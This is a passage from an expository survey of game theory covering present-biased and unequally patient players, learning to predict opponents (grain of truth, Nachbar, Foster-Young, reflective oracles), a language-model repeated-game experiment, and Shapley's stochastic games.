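With β = 1, this gives the familiar threshold of δ = 1/2. At δ = 0.6, δ/(1 − δ) is 1.5, so cooperation requires β to be at least 2/3. At δ = 0.9, a β of 1/9 is enough, so long-run patience can make up for a strong bias towards the present.

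Now let δ be 0.6 and β be 0.5. One round in advance, the player wants to cooperate. β multiplies both the gain from defecting and the losses that follow, so it cancels out, and the losses, worth 3, outweigh the gain of 2. When the round arrives, the gain counts in full but β halves the losses to 1.5, so the player defects. The player can therefore sincerely promise to start cooperating next round and then defect, so a partner needs to know β as well as δ to predict what the player will do.

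Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, analyse such games in general. They define an effective discount factor, the constant factor that would give a steady stream of payoffs the same total:

βδ/(1 − δ + βδ)

In the standard dilemma, the effective factor has to be at least 1/2, which is the condition just derived. If players can use a public random draw, every equilibrium payoff of the present-biased game is also an equilibrium payoff for exponential discounters with the effective factor. The reverse doesn't always hold, so replacing β and δ with the effective factor can overstate which payoffs the players can sustain.

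With exponential discounting and a public random draw, raising δ never removes an equilibrium payoff. Chade and colleagues prove that under present bias, raising either β or δ can remove one. In their example δ is 0.7, and one equilibrium gives player 2 a payoff of −1 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Departing from it would give 0 in the first round and then 2/11 per round, the worst continuation available. When β is 11/21, the effective discount factor is 0.55, and staying and departing both have a normalised value of 0.1. If β rises to 12/21, the later rounds count for more and departing is worth about 0.104, so no equilibrium can hold player 2 down to 0.1.

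An exponential discounter's opponents could punish a departure with the equilibrium worth 0.1. That doesn't work here because, seen from the round before, −1 followed by a steady 1 is worth 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, which is better than 2/11. The problem can't arise if the minimax payoffs are the payoffs of a stage-game equilibrium in which no player randomises, so raising β or δ never removes an equilibrium payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

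Present bias also undermines the one-shot deviation principle, since a player may not want to depart from a strategy now but may want to plan a departure for later. Chade and colleagues give an example from a prisoner's dilemma with β = 1/3 and δ = 6/7, in which a strategy requires player 2 to defect in the next round. Defecting gives player 2 a payoff of 2 in that round and an average of 5/7 afterwards, while cooperating would give 1 in every round. When the round arrives, the normalised weights are 1/3 on the current payoff and 2/3 on the later average, so player 2 values defecting at 8/7 and prefers it to cooperating, which is worth 1. One round earlier, the weights on those same payoffs are 1/7 and 6/7, so defecting is worth only 44/49 and player 2 would rather plan to cooperate.

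The disagreement arises because the strategy rewards a departure. If cooperating in that round led to permanent mutual defection instead, the player would prefer at both times to defect. Chade and colleagues prove that the same fix works for every equilibrium course of play, because the players can always respond to a departure with the equilibrium continuation that is worst for whoever departed. A lone saver has no opponents who can respond like this. The folk theorem also holds as β and δ approach 1, using Fudenberg and Maskin's strategies, at least when holding players to their minimax payoffs doesn't require randomising.

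### When one player is more patient

Suppose that in each round two players choose at the same time between two outcomes. If they choose the same one, it gives 6 to one player and 1 to the other, and each outcome favours a different player. If they choose differently, both get 0. If the players share a discount factor, each round has the same weight for both, so their normalised averages add up to 7 however they take turns getting the 6. No order of turns can therefore be better for both players than another.

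With different discount factors, the same round has different weights. If the patient player has δ = 0.9 and the impatient one has δ = 0.3, the normalised weights are:

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient player | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| Impatient player | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

The impatient player gives more weight than the patient player to the first two rounds and less to every later round. If the impatient player gets the 6 in rounds 0 and 1 and the patient player gets it from round 2 on, the impatient player averages 6 − 5 × 0.3² = 5.55 and the patient player averages 1 + 5 × 0.9² = 5.05. If they took turns instead, with the impatient player first, they would average 4.85 and 3.37, respectively.

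*Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that such trades typically let players reach payoffs that no mixture of stage-game outcomes could give them. It also shows that many of these trades can't be part of an equilibrium, however patient the players are, even if each trade gives both players more overall than their minimax payoffs.

A workable trade has to leave each player at least their minimax payoff at every point, not just on average from the start. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the impatient player exploits the patient one for two rounds and the patient player then exploits the impatient one forever, they average 4.55 and 4.05 with the same discount factors, more than the 3 each from steady cooperation. But after those two rounds the impatient player gets 0 per round and could get the minimax payoff of 1 by defecting. The patient player can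 foresee this and has no reason to make the early concessions. Making both players more patient might lengthen the first phase, but the second would still give the impatient player less than the minimax payoff. The trade in the coordination game meets the condition because both outcomes are stage-game equilibria, so neither player gains by departing from either.

The players may also need a shared random draw to reach the payoffs they want. With a common and sufficiently high δ, they can rotate between outcomes instead. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, show that this can fail when discount factors differ, contrary to what Lehrer and Pauzner asserted. In their model, a patient and an impatient player divide an endless series of indivisible prizes. For some pairs of discount factors, the set of payoffs they can reach without a draw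 has a gap between any two points. This is a problem for equilibria that rely on giving a player an exact continuation value, since that value may fall in a gap.

Differences in patience can also develop during play. *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility* (Kochov and Song, 2022) lets each player's discount factor depend on the current outcome. If a good outcome makes a player less patient, whoever has just done well should concede the next round, which then makes the other player less patient. Alternating can therefore be better for both players than a steady outcome, even if they start out identical. If a good outcome makes a player more patient, the advantage builds up, and the other player eventually gets too little to keep cooperating. In symmetric games of this second kind, an efficient plan can be an equilibrium only if it treats the players alike.

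Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested the 6-and-1 game with 204 participants at Princeton. After each round, each player had a separate chance of continuing to earn payoffs. Both kept choosing actions either way, so players couldn't tell when their own earnings had stopped. Pairs could chat before each of ten repeated games. In the last five games, when both players had a 90% chance of continuing to earn, pairs took turns in 91% of games. When one had a 90% chance and the other 30%, pairs traded in 93% of games, with the impatient player getting the 6 first and the patient player getting it for the rest of the observed rounds.

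Most of those pairs gave the impatient player three rounds instead of the two that maximise the sum of the averages, but this lowers the sum only from 10.6 to about 10.5. Even when the chances were as close as 40% and 30%, players usually let the less patient one go first, and they coordinated more often than pairs who both had a 30% chance. These results show that people can find a trade when they can talk. Neither outcome in this game tempts a player to depart from it, so the results don't show whether people would keep to a trade that did, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

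### Counting every round equally

A player who doesn't discount at all can't simply add up an endless stream. One alternative is the long-run average, the limit of

(u₀ + u₁ + … + u_T₋₁)/T

as the number of rounds, T, grows. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, notes that this limit may not exist. If a player gets 0 for one round, 3 for two rounds, 0 for four, 3 for eight and so on, the running average keeps moving between about 1 and 2. Theorists then have to choose a convention, such as using the lowest level to which the average keeps returning.

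The payoffs in any finite number of rounds don't affect the long-run average. Suppose a player gets 0 in each of the first million rounds and 3 in every round after that. After T rounds, the average is 3(T − 1,000,000)/T. This is 2.997 after a billion rounds and approaches 3, which is also the long-run average for a player who gets 3 from the start. If payoffs are bounded, changing a finite number of them changes the sum by a fixed amount, and that amount divided by T approaches zero as T grows.

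This makes punishment easy to arrange. In the previous section's example of escalating threats, ten rounds of punishing reduce the punisher's total payoff by about 21 but don't change the long-run average, so the punisher has no reason to refuse. Sorin reports that requiring subgame perfection therefore doesn't reduce the infinite game's set of equilibrium payoffs, which still contains every feasible combination that gives each player at least the minimax payoff.

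But a player who maximises the long-run average also has no reason to choose well in this round, or in the next thousand. The player can always put off a good course of action for one more round without lowering the average, but may lose all of its benefit by putting it off forever. Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, connect a similar pattern to the way people perceive large quantities. For example, nobody can see the difference between a billion dollar bills and a billion and one. In their number system, one extra round out of a huge number makes no difference to a player, although all the rounds together do.

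The *overtaking criterion* gives finite stretches some weight by comparing running totals instead of averages. One stream is better than another if, from some round onwards, its total stays ahead by at least some fixed positive amount. For example, 4, 3, 3, 3, … is better than 3, 3, 3, 3, … because its total is always 1 higher, although both have a long-run average of 3. Under this criterion the punisher's loss of 21 counts, so the escalating threats are needed again.

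The overtaking criterion still gives no advantage to receiving a payoff earlier. It also leaves some streams unranked. For example, it can't rank 5, 0, 5, 0, … against 0, 5, 0, 5, … because the first stream's total is ahead by 5 after each odd round but level after each even round, so it never stays ahead. An exponential discounter would prefer the first stream at any δ.

### Strategies that work at every high discount factor

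Discounting is still usable when players don't know the exact value of δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* studies strategies that remain an equilibrium at every δ above some threshold, an idea that comes from David Blackwell's 1962 work on decisions by a single person. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger meets this requirement because it is a subgame perfect equilibrium at every δ from 1/2 upwards, so the players only need to know that δ is at least 1/2. The requirement also suits players that are groups, such as countries or firms, because all sufficiently patient members will agree on the strategy even if their values of δ differ.

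Many strategies that require a player to randomise are equilibria only for an exact value of δ, the weight the player puts on next round's rewards. A player will randomise between two actions only if they are worth exactly the same. Suppose one action pays 1 less than the other now, and the strategy makes up for it with an extra 1.25 next round. The actions are worth the same only if 1.25δ = 1, so δ must be 0.8. At 0.81 the player strictly prefers to wait for the extra reward, and at 0.79 the player strictly prefers the 1 now, so the equilibrium depends on knowing δ exactly.

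If players see all past actions, this matters only for certain punishments. In some games, the other players must randomise to hold a player to the minimax payoff, and the current round's payoffs alone must now make them indifferent between the actions they use. This can make the worst available punishment milder. A folk theorem still holds once the minimax payoff is adjusted for this.

Randomising becomes more important when players can't see one another's actions. In the paper's example, two firms observe only whether the market price is high. The chance of a high price is 90% if both cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. Defecting is hard to detect when the other firm cooperates, because it lowers the chance of a high price by only 10 percentage points, compared with 70 when the other firm defects. Firms that sometimes defect on purpose therefore get better evidence about each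 other, which can raise their payoffs if δ is known. They can't sustain this randomising without knowing δ exactly. If there is also no public random draw, the paper shows that, apart from exceptional cases, players in such games can use only fixed actions or stage-game equilibria in each round.

The restriction is most severe when each player receives a private signal about the other's actions and the signals are independent once the actions are fixed. Neither player can then tell whether the other has seen evidence that calls for punishment. A player who punishes after one signal and cooperates after another must be indifferent between punishing and cooperating, which again requires a particular δ. For a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, the paper proves that the only equilibrium outcome robust to δ is permanent defection, however patient the players are.

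## Can players learn to predict one another?

An equilibrium, including one that holds at every high δ, assumes that each player already knows the other's strategy. When players have to work it out from what they observe, their forecasts can change the behavior they are forecasting, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain. Row's forecast of Column determines what Row does, and Column, who is trying to forecast Row at the same time, may respond in a way that makes Row's forecast wrong.

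Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate the problem with matching pennies. Each player turns a coin to heads or tails. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they don't:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose Column has alternated between heads and tails for ten rounds, and tails seems to be next. Row expects tails and plays tails. But if Column is as good at forecasting as Row, Column expects Row to play tails and plays heads. Two confident forecasts can't both be right, because whoever was about to lose would switch. The only stable outcome is for both players to toss a fair coin and forecast heads with probability 1/2. Predicting an opponent therefore means getting the probabilities right, which may not reveal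 the next move.

### Beliefs with a grain of truth

A Bayesian player starts with a belief, which is a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using, and updates it after every round using Bayes' rule. The opponent may be learning too, but the player still only has to learn the opponent's strategy, because that strategy already specifies how the opponent will react to anything it discovers.

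Suppose Column plays tit for tat, but Row thinks there is only a 1% chance of this and a 99% chance that Column tosses a fair coin every round. Tit for tat fixes Column's next move, and a coin would produce that move only half the time, so each round doubles the odds in favour of tit for tat. They start at 1 to 99, pass even after seven rounds, and exceed 99 to 1 after 14. If Row had begun with a probability of one in a billion, the odds would have taken 37 rounds to exceed 99 to 1. Row would go on forecasting a coin toss for ever only if the initial probability of tit for tat were zero.

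A belief has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players with such beliefs learn to predict one another in any discounted repeated game with perfect monitoring, provided every player chooses a best reply to their belief. With probability 1, their forecasts of the path of play (the sequence of actions they actually take) become as accurate as we like, and the path comes to resemble that of a Nash equilibrium.

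*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents the theorem in two steps. First, the players reach a point where each replies almost optimally to a forecast that fits what they observe. Second, a separate result shows that such play matches play in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The survey article *Belief Learning* notes that a weaker condition than a grain of truth is also enough. A player's belief only has to give positive probability to every set of paths that has a positive chance of occurring.

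The theorem covers only the path the players take. Suppose two players in the usual prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.9, both intend to cooperate unconditionally. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other uses grim trigger and a 20% chance that the other always cooperates. These beliefs have a grain of truth, and cooperating in every round is a best reply to them. Both players therefore cooperate forever, and their forecasts are correct from the first round. But a grim-trigger player and an unconditional cooperator behave identically until someone defects, so the 80% never changes and each player stays wrong about what would follow a defection.

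Two players who both cooperate unconditionally aren't in a Nash equilibrium, but they produce the same path of play as two grim-trigger players, who are in equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer showed that, in general, one can change the players' strategies after histories that never occur so that the new strategies are an equilibrium and produce the same path.

The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium path the players will approach. That depends on the beliefs they start with, and the folk theorems show that the range of possible paths is very large when players are patient.

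### Why an open mind is not enough

A player can't guarantee a grain of truth by giving some weight to everything the opponent could do. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 1996, published the following year) gives a short argument for this. For any rule that forecasts an opponent's next move, there is an opponent who always plays heads when the rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 or less, and always plays tails otherwise. The rule's forecast of this opponent is wrong by at least 1/2 in every round, so no belief allows a player to learn to predict all strategies.

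A more modest plan is for each player to spread their belief over a wide range of simple strategies. Nachbar tries this in matching pennies with three strategies: always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round. If both players give each strategy some probability, and both use one of the three, they will learn to predict each other.

But none of the three is a best reply to such a belief. A player who might learn that the opponent always plays heads should be ready to exploit it, so the player's strategy must depend on what the opponent does. One best reply is to look at the opponent's first move and then repeat whichever action beats it. Suppose both players do this, and both begin with heads. From the second round on, Row always plays heads and Column always plays tails, so Column wins every time. Having seen both heads and tails, Row rules out the two constant strategies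 and concludes that Column is tossing a coin. Heads and tails do equally well against a coin, so Row has no reason to change. Row therefore keeps forecasting tails with probability 1/2, even though Column plays it every time.

We could add these watchful strategies to the players' beliefs, but the best reply to the larger set would be even more complicated. For example, if each player believes that the other remembers at most *k* rounds, then in games like this a best reply requires remembering more than *k* rounds.

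Nachbar's theorem makes this general. He considers sets of strategies that are *neutral*, which means roughly that they don't depend on the payoffs, that they treat the two players and their actions alike, and that they include simple variations on each strategy. They must also include a non-random version of any strategy that randomises. The theorem applies when neither player has an action that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the opponent does. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs can then meet two conditions at once:

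- whenever both players use strategies from the set, they learn to predict the path of play;
- each player has a best reply that belongs to the set.

In matching pennies, rock–paper–scissors and some coordination games, the conflict arises at every discount factor. The theorem does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always best in the stage game.

The proof for matching pennies relies on what Nachbar later called an "evil twin". For any strategy of Row's that doesn't randomise, Column has a strategy that beats it in every round, which gives Row −1 each time, although Row could average 0 by tossing a coin. If Row could learn to predict this evil twin, Row would eventually abandon the original strategy, so that strategy can't have been a best reply. If Row couldn't learn to predict it, the first condition fails, because a neutral set that includes Row's strategy also includes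 one that beats it.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) proves a stronger version for a large class of discounted games. *Belief Learning* reports that this version also holds for players who accept replies that are very nearly best. These results rule out one explanation of equilibrium, in which players start with open-minded beliefs and reach equilibrium through learning alone. Learning can still succeed if two players happen to start with compatible beliefs, but then much of the coordination that the theory was meant to explain happened before the first round.

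Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks for too much. Players only need to predict the play that results when both choose well, not every combination of strategies in the set. In the coordination game with High and Low, an evil twin would have to keep choosing Low against High, which lowers the twin's payoff by 4 per round. An opponent who is trying to do well won't behave like this, so it doesn't matter if a player could never learn to predict the twin.

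Norman's test for whether a game is safe compares a player's minimax payoff with the most the player can get by committing to a single action, if the opponent makes a best reply and breaks any ties in the way that is worst for the player. In the coordination game, the minimax payoff is 0.8, which the opponent imposes by choosing High a fifth of the time. Committing to High yields 4. In matching pennies, the minimax payoff is 0, and committing to either action yields −1.

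When the second payoff is lower for both players, as in matching pennies, Norman finds that Nachbar's conflict remains, at least if the players are impatient. For coordination games, he proves that there are nearly optimal strategies that the players can learn to predict if each believes that the other has a limited memory, with a known limit that is high enough, and considers all such strategies equally likely. Play then approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

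### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Nachbar's results concern particular kinds of belief. Foster and Young's impossibility theorem applies to any belief and any forecasting method, but it covers fewer games and depends on players being uncertain about each other's payoffs.

In a modified version of matching pennies, Column gets *v* for playing tails against heads, 1 for playing heads against tails, and 0 when the coins match. Before the game starts, *v* is drawn at random from a continuous range around 1, and only Column learns its value. Row's payoffs vary in a similar way. We first assume that both players are myopic. If Column thinks Row will play heads with probability *p*, tails is worth *pv* and heads is worth 1 − *p*. Column will randomize only if these are equal. For instance, if *p* is 0.48, *v* has to be 0.52/0.48, or 1.08333….

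Column's forecast depends only on what has happened so far, because *v* tells Column nothing about Row. There are infinitely many possible histories, but they can be listed, and each gives one forecast and so one value of *v* that would make Column indifferent. Since *v* is drawn from a continuous range, the chance that it exactly equals one of these values is zero. Column therefore never randomises, and by the same argument neither does Row. Because both players choose definite actions, at least one of them makes a bad forecast in every round of matching pennies.

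Patience makes the proof harder, because far-sighted players have more ways to learn and can respond to each other's past moves without randomising. Foster and Young show that if both players did learn to predict, they would at some point have to randomise for many rounds in a row, and this again requires an exact indifference that has probability zero. Their theorem assumes that:

- the game is close to a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every action;
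- the differences in payoffs are small, independent draws from a continuous range, made once before play begins;
- players choose exact best replies, with any discount factors below 1;
- players base their forecasts only on the actions they observe.

With probability 1, at least one player then never learns to predict, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. "Never learns" means that the average squared error of the player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* accordingly claims in its published abstract that forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". This is a weaker result than the one for myopic players, whose forecasts fail in every round.

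The result depends heavily on exact optimisation. A player willing to accept a tiny loss can randomise without being exactly indifferent, and *Belief Learning* points out that the failure to converge applies to players who optimise exactly rather than nearly. The theorem also does not rule out regularities that an outsider could see, such as the stable long-run frequencies of fictitious play.

### Players who can reason about players like themselves

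The *grain of truth problem* is to find a broad set of strategies that includes best replies to beliefs about that same set. It is hard to solve with ordinary computer programs. If program A predicts program B by simulating it, and B predicts A in the same way, neither simulation finishes. A general method for predicting programs would also lead to a contradiction, because someone could write a program that uses the method to predict its own output and then does the opposite.

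*Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids the contradiction with an imaginary device. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers questions a program can't settle by itself. A reflective oracle takes a number and a program, which may itself consult the oracle. It answers yes if the program's chance of producing a 1 is above the number, and no if the chance is below it. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

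The contrary program asks the oracle whether its own chance of producing a 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if no. Either answer, given with certainty, would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program produces a 1 half the time, so its chance is exactly 1/2 and a random answer is allowed. This is the same solution as tossing a fair coin in matching pennies. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

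*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses this device to build a suitable set of players. The set contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle could carry out, and each player's belief gives some weight to all of them. To find a best reply, a player must compare the expected payoffs of different actions, which depend on what the other programs will do. The oracle can settle these comparisons even when the other programs are making the same kind of comparison about the player. A program with the oracle can therefore carry out the best reply, so the best reply belongs to the set. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states that, as a result, each of these Bayesian players has a grain of truth about others as powerful as itself.

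This seems to conflict with Nachbar's theorem. One possible explanation is that the theorem requires a non-random version of every strategy that randomises. Here the randomness can come from the oracle's answers, and a program has no obvious way to replace a random answer with a fixed one while keeping the oracle consistent.

No one can build a reflective oracle, so the result shows that such players are logically possible but not how to make one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) comes somewhat closer to players that could be built. Its strategies are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, though it may never be able to tell when they have. The paper also includes players who use *Thompson sampling*, which means they pick one hypothesis at random,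 according to its current probability, and act for a while as though it were true.

### Reaching equilibrium without a lasting forecast

Players may also reach equilibrium by repeatedly revising their forecasts, even if those forecasts are often wrong. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), also by Foster and Young, each player adopts a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, makes a nearly best reply to it, and regularly tests it against recent play. For instance, a player who expects cooperation 80% of the time but sees it in only 55 of the last 100 rounds would adopt a new hypothesis.

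Wrong hypotheses tend to fail the tests, so the players keep searching. Once their hypotheses fit what the players are doing, the tests are usually passed and play can stay near an equilibrium for a long time. The players can be made to spend as large a share of the time as we like in an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game, even if they initially know nothing about each other's payoffs or strategies. This is compatible with the 2001 impossibility theorem because the players accept replies that are slightly worse than the best, and because a good hypothesis can still fail a test by bad luck, which makes them search again.

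Players can even do well with a model of the opponent that is always wrong. *Belief Learning* reports that nearly optimising versions of fictitious play converge to approximate equilibrium in all zero-sum games, including matching pennies, although each player wrongly assumes that the other ignores history. But Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that if players ignore one another's payoffs and have limited memories, any learning rule will fail to converge in some games.

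### A convergence result for AI agents

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this theory to language models. Kang argues that these models don't reliably choose the best reply to their full belief about the opponent's strategy, and that sampling describes their behavior better. In the paper's main procedure, an agent draws one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from its current belief, as in Thompson sampling, and then makes a best reply to that hypothesis.

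Sampling loses little once the evidence is strong. If the payoffs in every round lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the chance that two independent draws from the belief would differ. With probabilities of 90% and 10% on two hypotheses, this bound is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, the bound is about 0.02.

Kang proves that agents who follow this procedure eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The proof assumes that the agents see all past actions and that the game passes Norman's test for at least one of them, which excludes matching pennies. Each agent must also start with a finite set of hypotheses that includes the opponent's actual strategy, and the evidence must eventually rule out every hypothesis that would call for a different reply. The agents must then carry out the plans they select.

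The condition on the menu is the hardest to meet. The menu must contain the opponent's actual strategy, and because the opponent is also sampling and learning, that strategy includes how it will respond to new evidence. The theorem assumes a grain of truth without explaining where it comes from.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of a small open model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games: a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game between firms that choose when to run promotions, a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and a game between a buyer and a seller who chooses quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and from then on had a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. Kang ran every game 20 times under each procedure and scored rounds 190 to 200.

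The first score counted any action pair that belonged to a stage-game equilibrium or to a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The second counted only the cooperative one, and here the prompt described the cooperative strategy and told the agents to expect their opponents to follow it. In a third test, agents also had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations:

| Procedure | Any equilibrium | Cooperative equilibrium | Cooperative equilibrium, payoffs unknown |
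|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an action directly | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then reply to it | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer a strategy, then compare plans | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

Agents who predicted only the next move had the same description of the cooperative strategy as agents who compared plans. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who considers only the next round has no reason to cooperate, even if they correctly predict that the other player will. The agents who compared plans also took later rounds into account.

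The language model chose a label for the opponent's strategy from a menu, and a separate procedure simulated several plans against that strategy and picked the one with the highest payoff. Kang describes the cooperative test as showing whether agents can carry out a particular strategy once they have favourable beliefs. The agents always faced a copy of the same model using the same procedure, so the experiment doesn't test how they would cope with an opponent whose strategy wasn't on the menu.

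## When does a player gain by changing the state that later rounds start from?

In Kang's test games, one round affects the next only through what the players remember. In a shared fishery, each round also changes the stock of fish. If two fleets overfish this year, both will have poor catches next year, even if everyone forgets who took the fish.

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the general model of games in which players' actions affect the state that later rounds start from. In each round, the players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the actions together determine each player's payoff for the round and the probability of each possible next state. Players therefore often have to choose between a high payoff now and a better chance of reaching states with high payoffs later, as Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) point out in *A formula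 for the value of a stochastic game*. A repeated game is the special case with only one state.

### What a better state is worth

Let V(s) be the discounted total a player expects from a round that starts in state s, assuming for now that everyone responds only to the state. By the value recursion, an action is worth its payoff now plus δ times the expected V of the next state. What a player gains through the future by choosing action a instead of action b is therefore

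δ × (expected V of the next state after a − expected V of the next state after b)

If the next state can only be Good or Bad, this becomes

δ × (chance of Good after a − chance of Good after b) × (V(Good) − V(Bad))

A player has no reason to shape the state if any of the three factors is zero, which happens if the player is myopic, the two actions lead to Good equally often, or both states are worth the same. Otherwise, it is worth giving up some payoff now for a better state, up to the size of this gain.

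*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* describes a game with two states. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and gives the other player a benefit that is larger in one state than in the other. In one version, players reach the richer state only after a round in which both cooperated. The paper doesn't discount payoffs, but suppose we add a discount factor and set the benefit at 3 in the richer state and 1.5 in the poorer one.

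If Column always cooperates, Row gains 1 by defecting, but the next round then starts in the poorer state, where Row receives 1.5 instead of 3. If Row cooperates in that round, the richer state returns, so Row's total loss is 1.5, one round after the gain. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 1.5δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 2/3. Two players who cooperate unconditionally are then in a subgame perfect equilibrium, because a defector loses enough through the change of state that neither player has to retaliate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same strategies would not be an equilibrium at any positive δ.

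If Column always defects, Row can't bring back the richer state alone. Row's action then has no effect on the next state, so Row should defect too. Whether Row can change the state depends on what Column does, so Row still has to predict Column's action. Economists face the same difficulty when they calculate how competing firms will behave. Shum explains in *Introduction to dynamic oligopoly models* that the value of each state to a firm depends on its rival's strategy, so the values and strategies have to be worked out together.

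### Shapley's theorem for zero-sum games

Shapley's theorem covers two-player games with finitely many states and actions, in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Each state has a value, the expected discounted total that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent player 1 from exceeding. Both players have optimal strategies that are *stationary*: they depend only on the current state, so neither player gains an advantage by remembering how play reached it.

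In Shapley's original version, play has some chance of ending at every step, which has the same effect as discounting (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). Attia and Oliu-Barton note that the method also works when the chance of ending depends on the state and the actions. A player can then influence whether there is a next round.

The values can be found by repeated correction:

1. Guess a value for every state.
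2. For each state, write out the payoff table and add δ times the expected guess for the next state to every entry.
3. Find the value of each table as a one-round zero-sum game.
4. Use the results as the new guesses and repeat.

Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, calls the rule that turns old guesses into new ones the Shapley operator.

Discounting makes the guesses converge. If δ is 0.9 and every guess is within 10 of the true value, each entry in the new tables is wrong by at most 9. Adding 9 to every entry of a zero-sum table adds 9 to its value, and raising only some of them by 9 can't add more. So the new guesses are wrong by at most 9, the next ones by at most 8.1, and after 44 passes the error is below 0.1. The same argument shows that only one set of values can be correct, because each pass would bring any two sets closer together. Without discounting,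 the errors might not shrink.

In a small example with two states, A and B, Column pays Row 1 in every round that starts in A and nothing in rounds that start in B. In every round, each player turns a coin to heads or tails, and the next round starts in A if the coins match and in B if they don't. With δ = 0.9 and initial guesses of 0, the first pass gives new guesses of 1 for A and 0 for B. The second gives 1.45 and 0.45, the 22nd gives 5.01 and 4.01, and the guesses approach 5.5 and 4.5.

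The coins don't affect the current payoff, so myopic players wouldn't care how they turned them. If the players are far-sighted, Row gains 0.9 and Column loses 0.9 when the next round starts in A instead of B, so both want to influence the state. If Row knew that Column would play heads, Row would play heads too. But the optimal strategy for each player is to toss a fair coin, which leaves the other unable to change the odds.

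Attia and Oliu-Barton also describe a 1976 proof by Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg that the values, put on a per-round scale, approach a limit as δ approaches 1. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman later showed that each player has a strategy that is nearly optimal at every sufficiently high δ. Unlike Shapley's stationary strategies, these depend on the payoffs observed in earlier rounds.

When payoffs don't add up to zero, a table can have several equilibria with different values, so there may be no single number to carry into the next pass. Stationary equilibria still exist, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending Shapley's existence result to games with any number of players and any payoffs.

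### Strategies that respond only to the state

Economists usually call such an equilibrium a *Markov perfect equilibrium*. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) defines it as a subgame perfect equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the parts of the history that affect payoffs from now on. Two histories that leave the same stock of fish, for instance, must lead to the same catches. If a game doesn't specify its states, Maskin and Tirole derive them by grouping histories as coarsely as possible, provided that no player has a reason to distinguish between histories in a group when the others don't.

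The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so its only Markov perfect equilibrium is permanent defection. The definition of Markov perfect equilibrium excludes grim trigger, tit for tat and most of the other strategies used in the folk theorems.

Maskin and Tirole don't dismiss such strategies, but they think Markov strategies deserve equal attention. Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rational play. They don't depend on past events that no longer affect payoffs, and they prevent trivial events from having large effects. Restricting a model to them also leaves fewer equilibria and fewer quantities to estimate from data, and it helps economists isolate how a state, such as a firm's capacity, affects what happens.

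Ariel Rubinstein objected to the similar assumption of stationary strategies in models of bargaining. Suppose a player's strategy is always to ask for half, but they have asked for 60% in each of the last 17 rounds. Under this assumption, the other player must still expect them to ask for half in round 18, although anyone who learned from experience would expect 60% again. Maskin and Tirole sympathise, but reply that Rubinstein's example seems to involve players who are unsure of each other's preferences. For those games they recommend a version of the concept in which players revise their beliefs.

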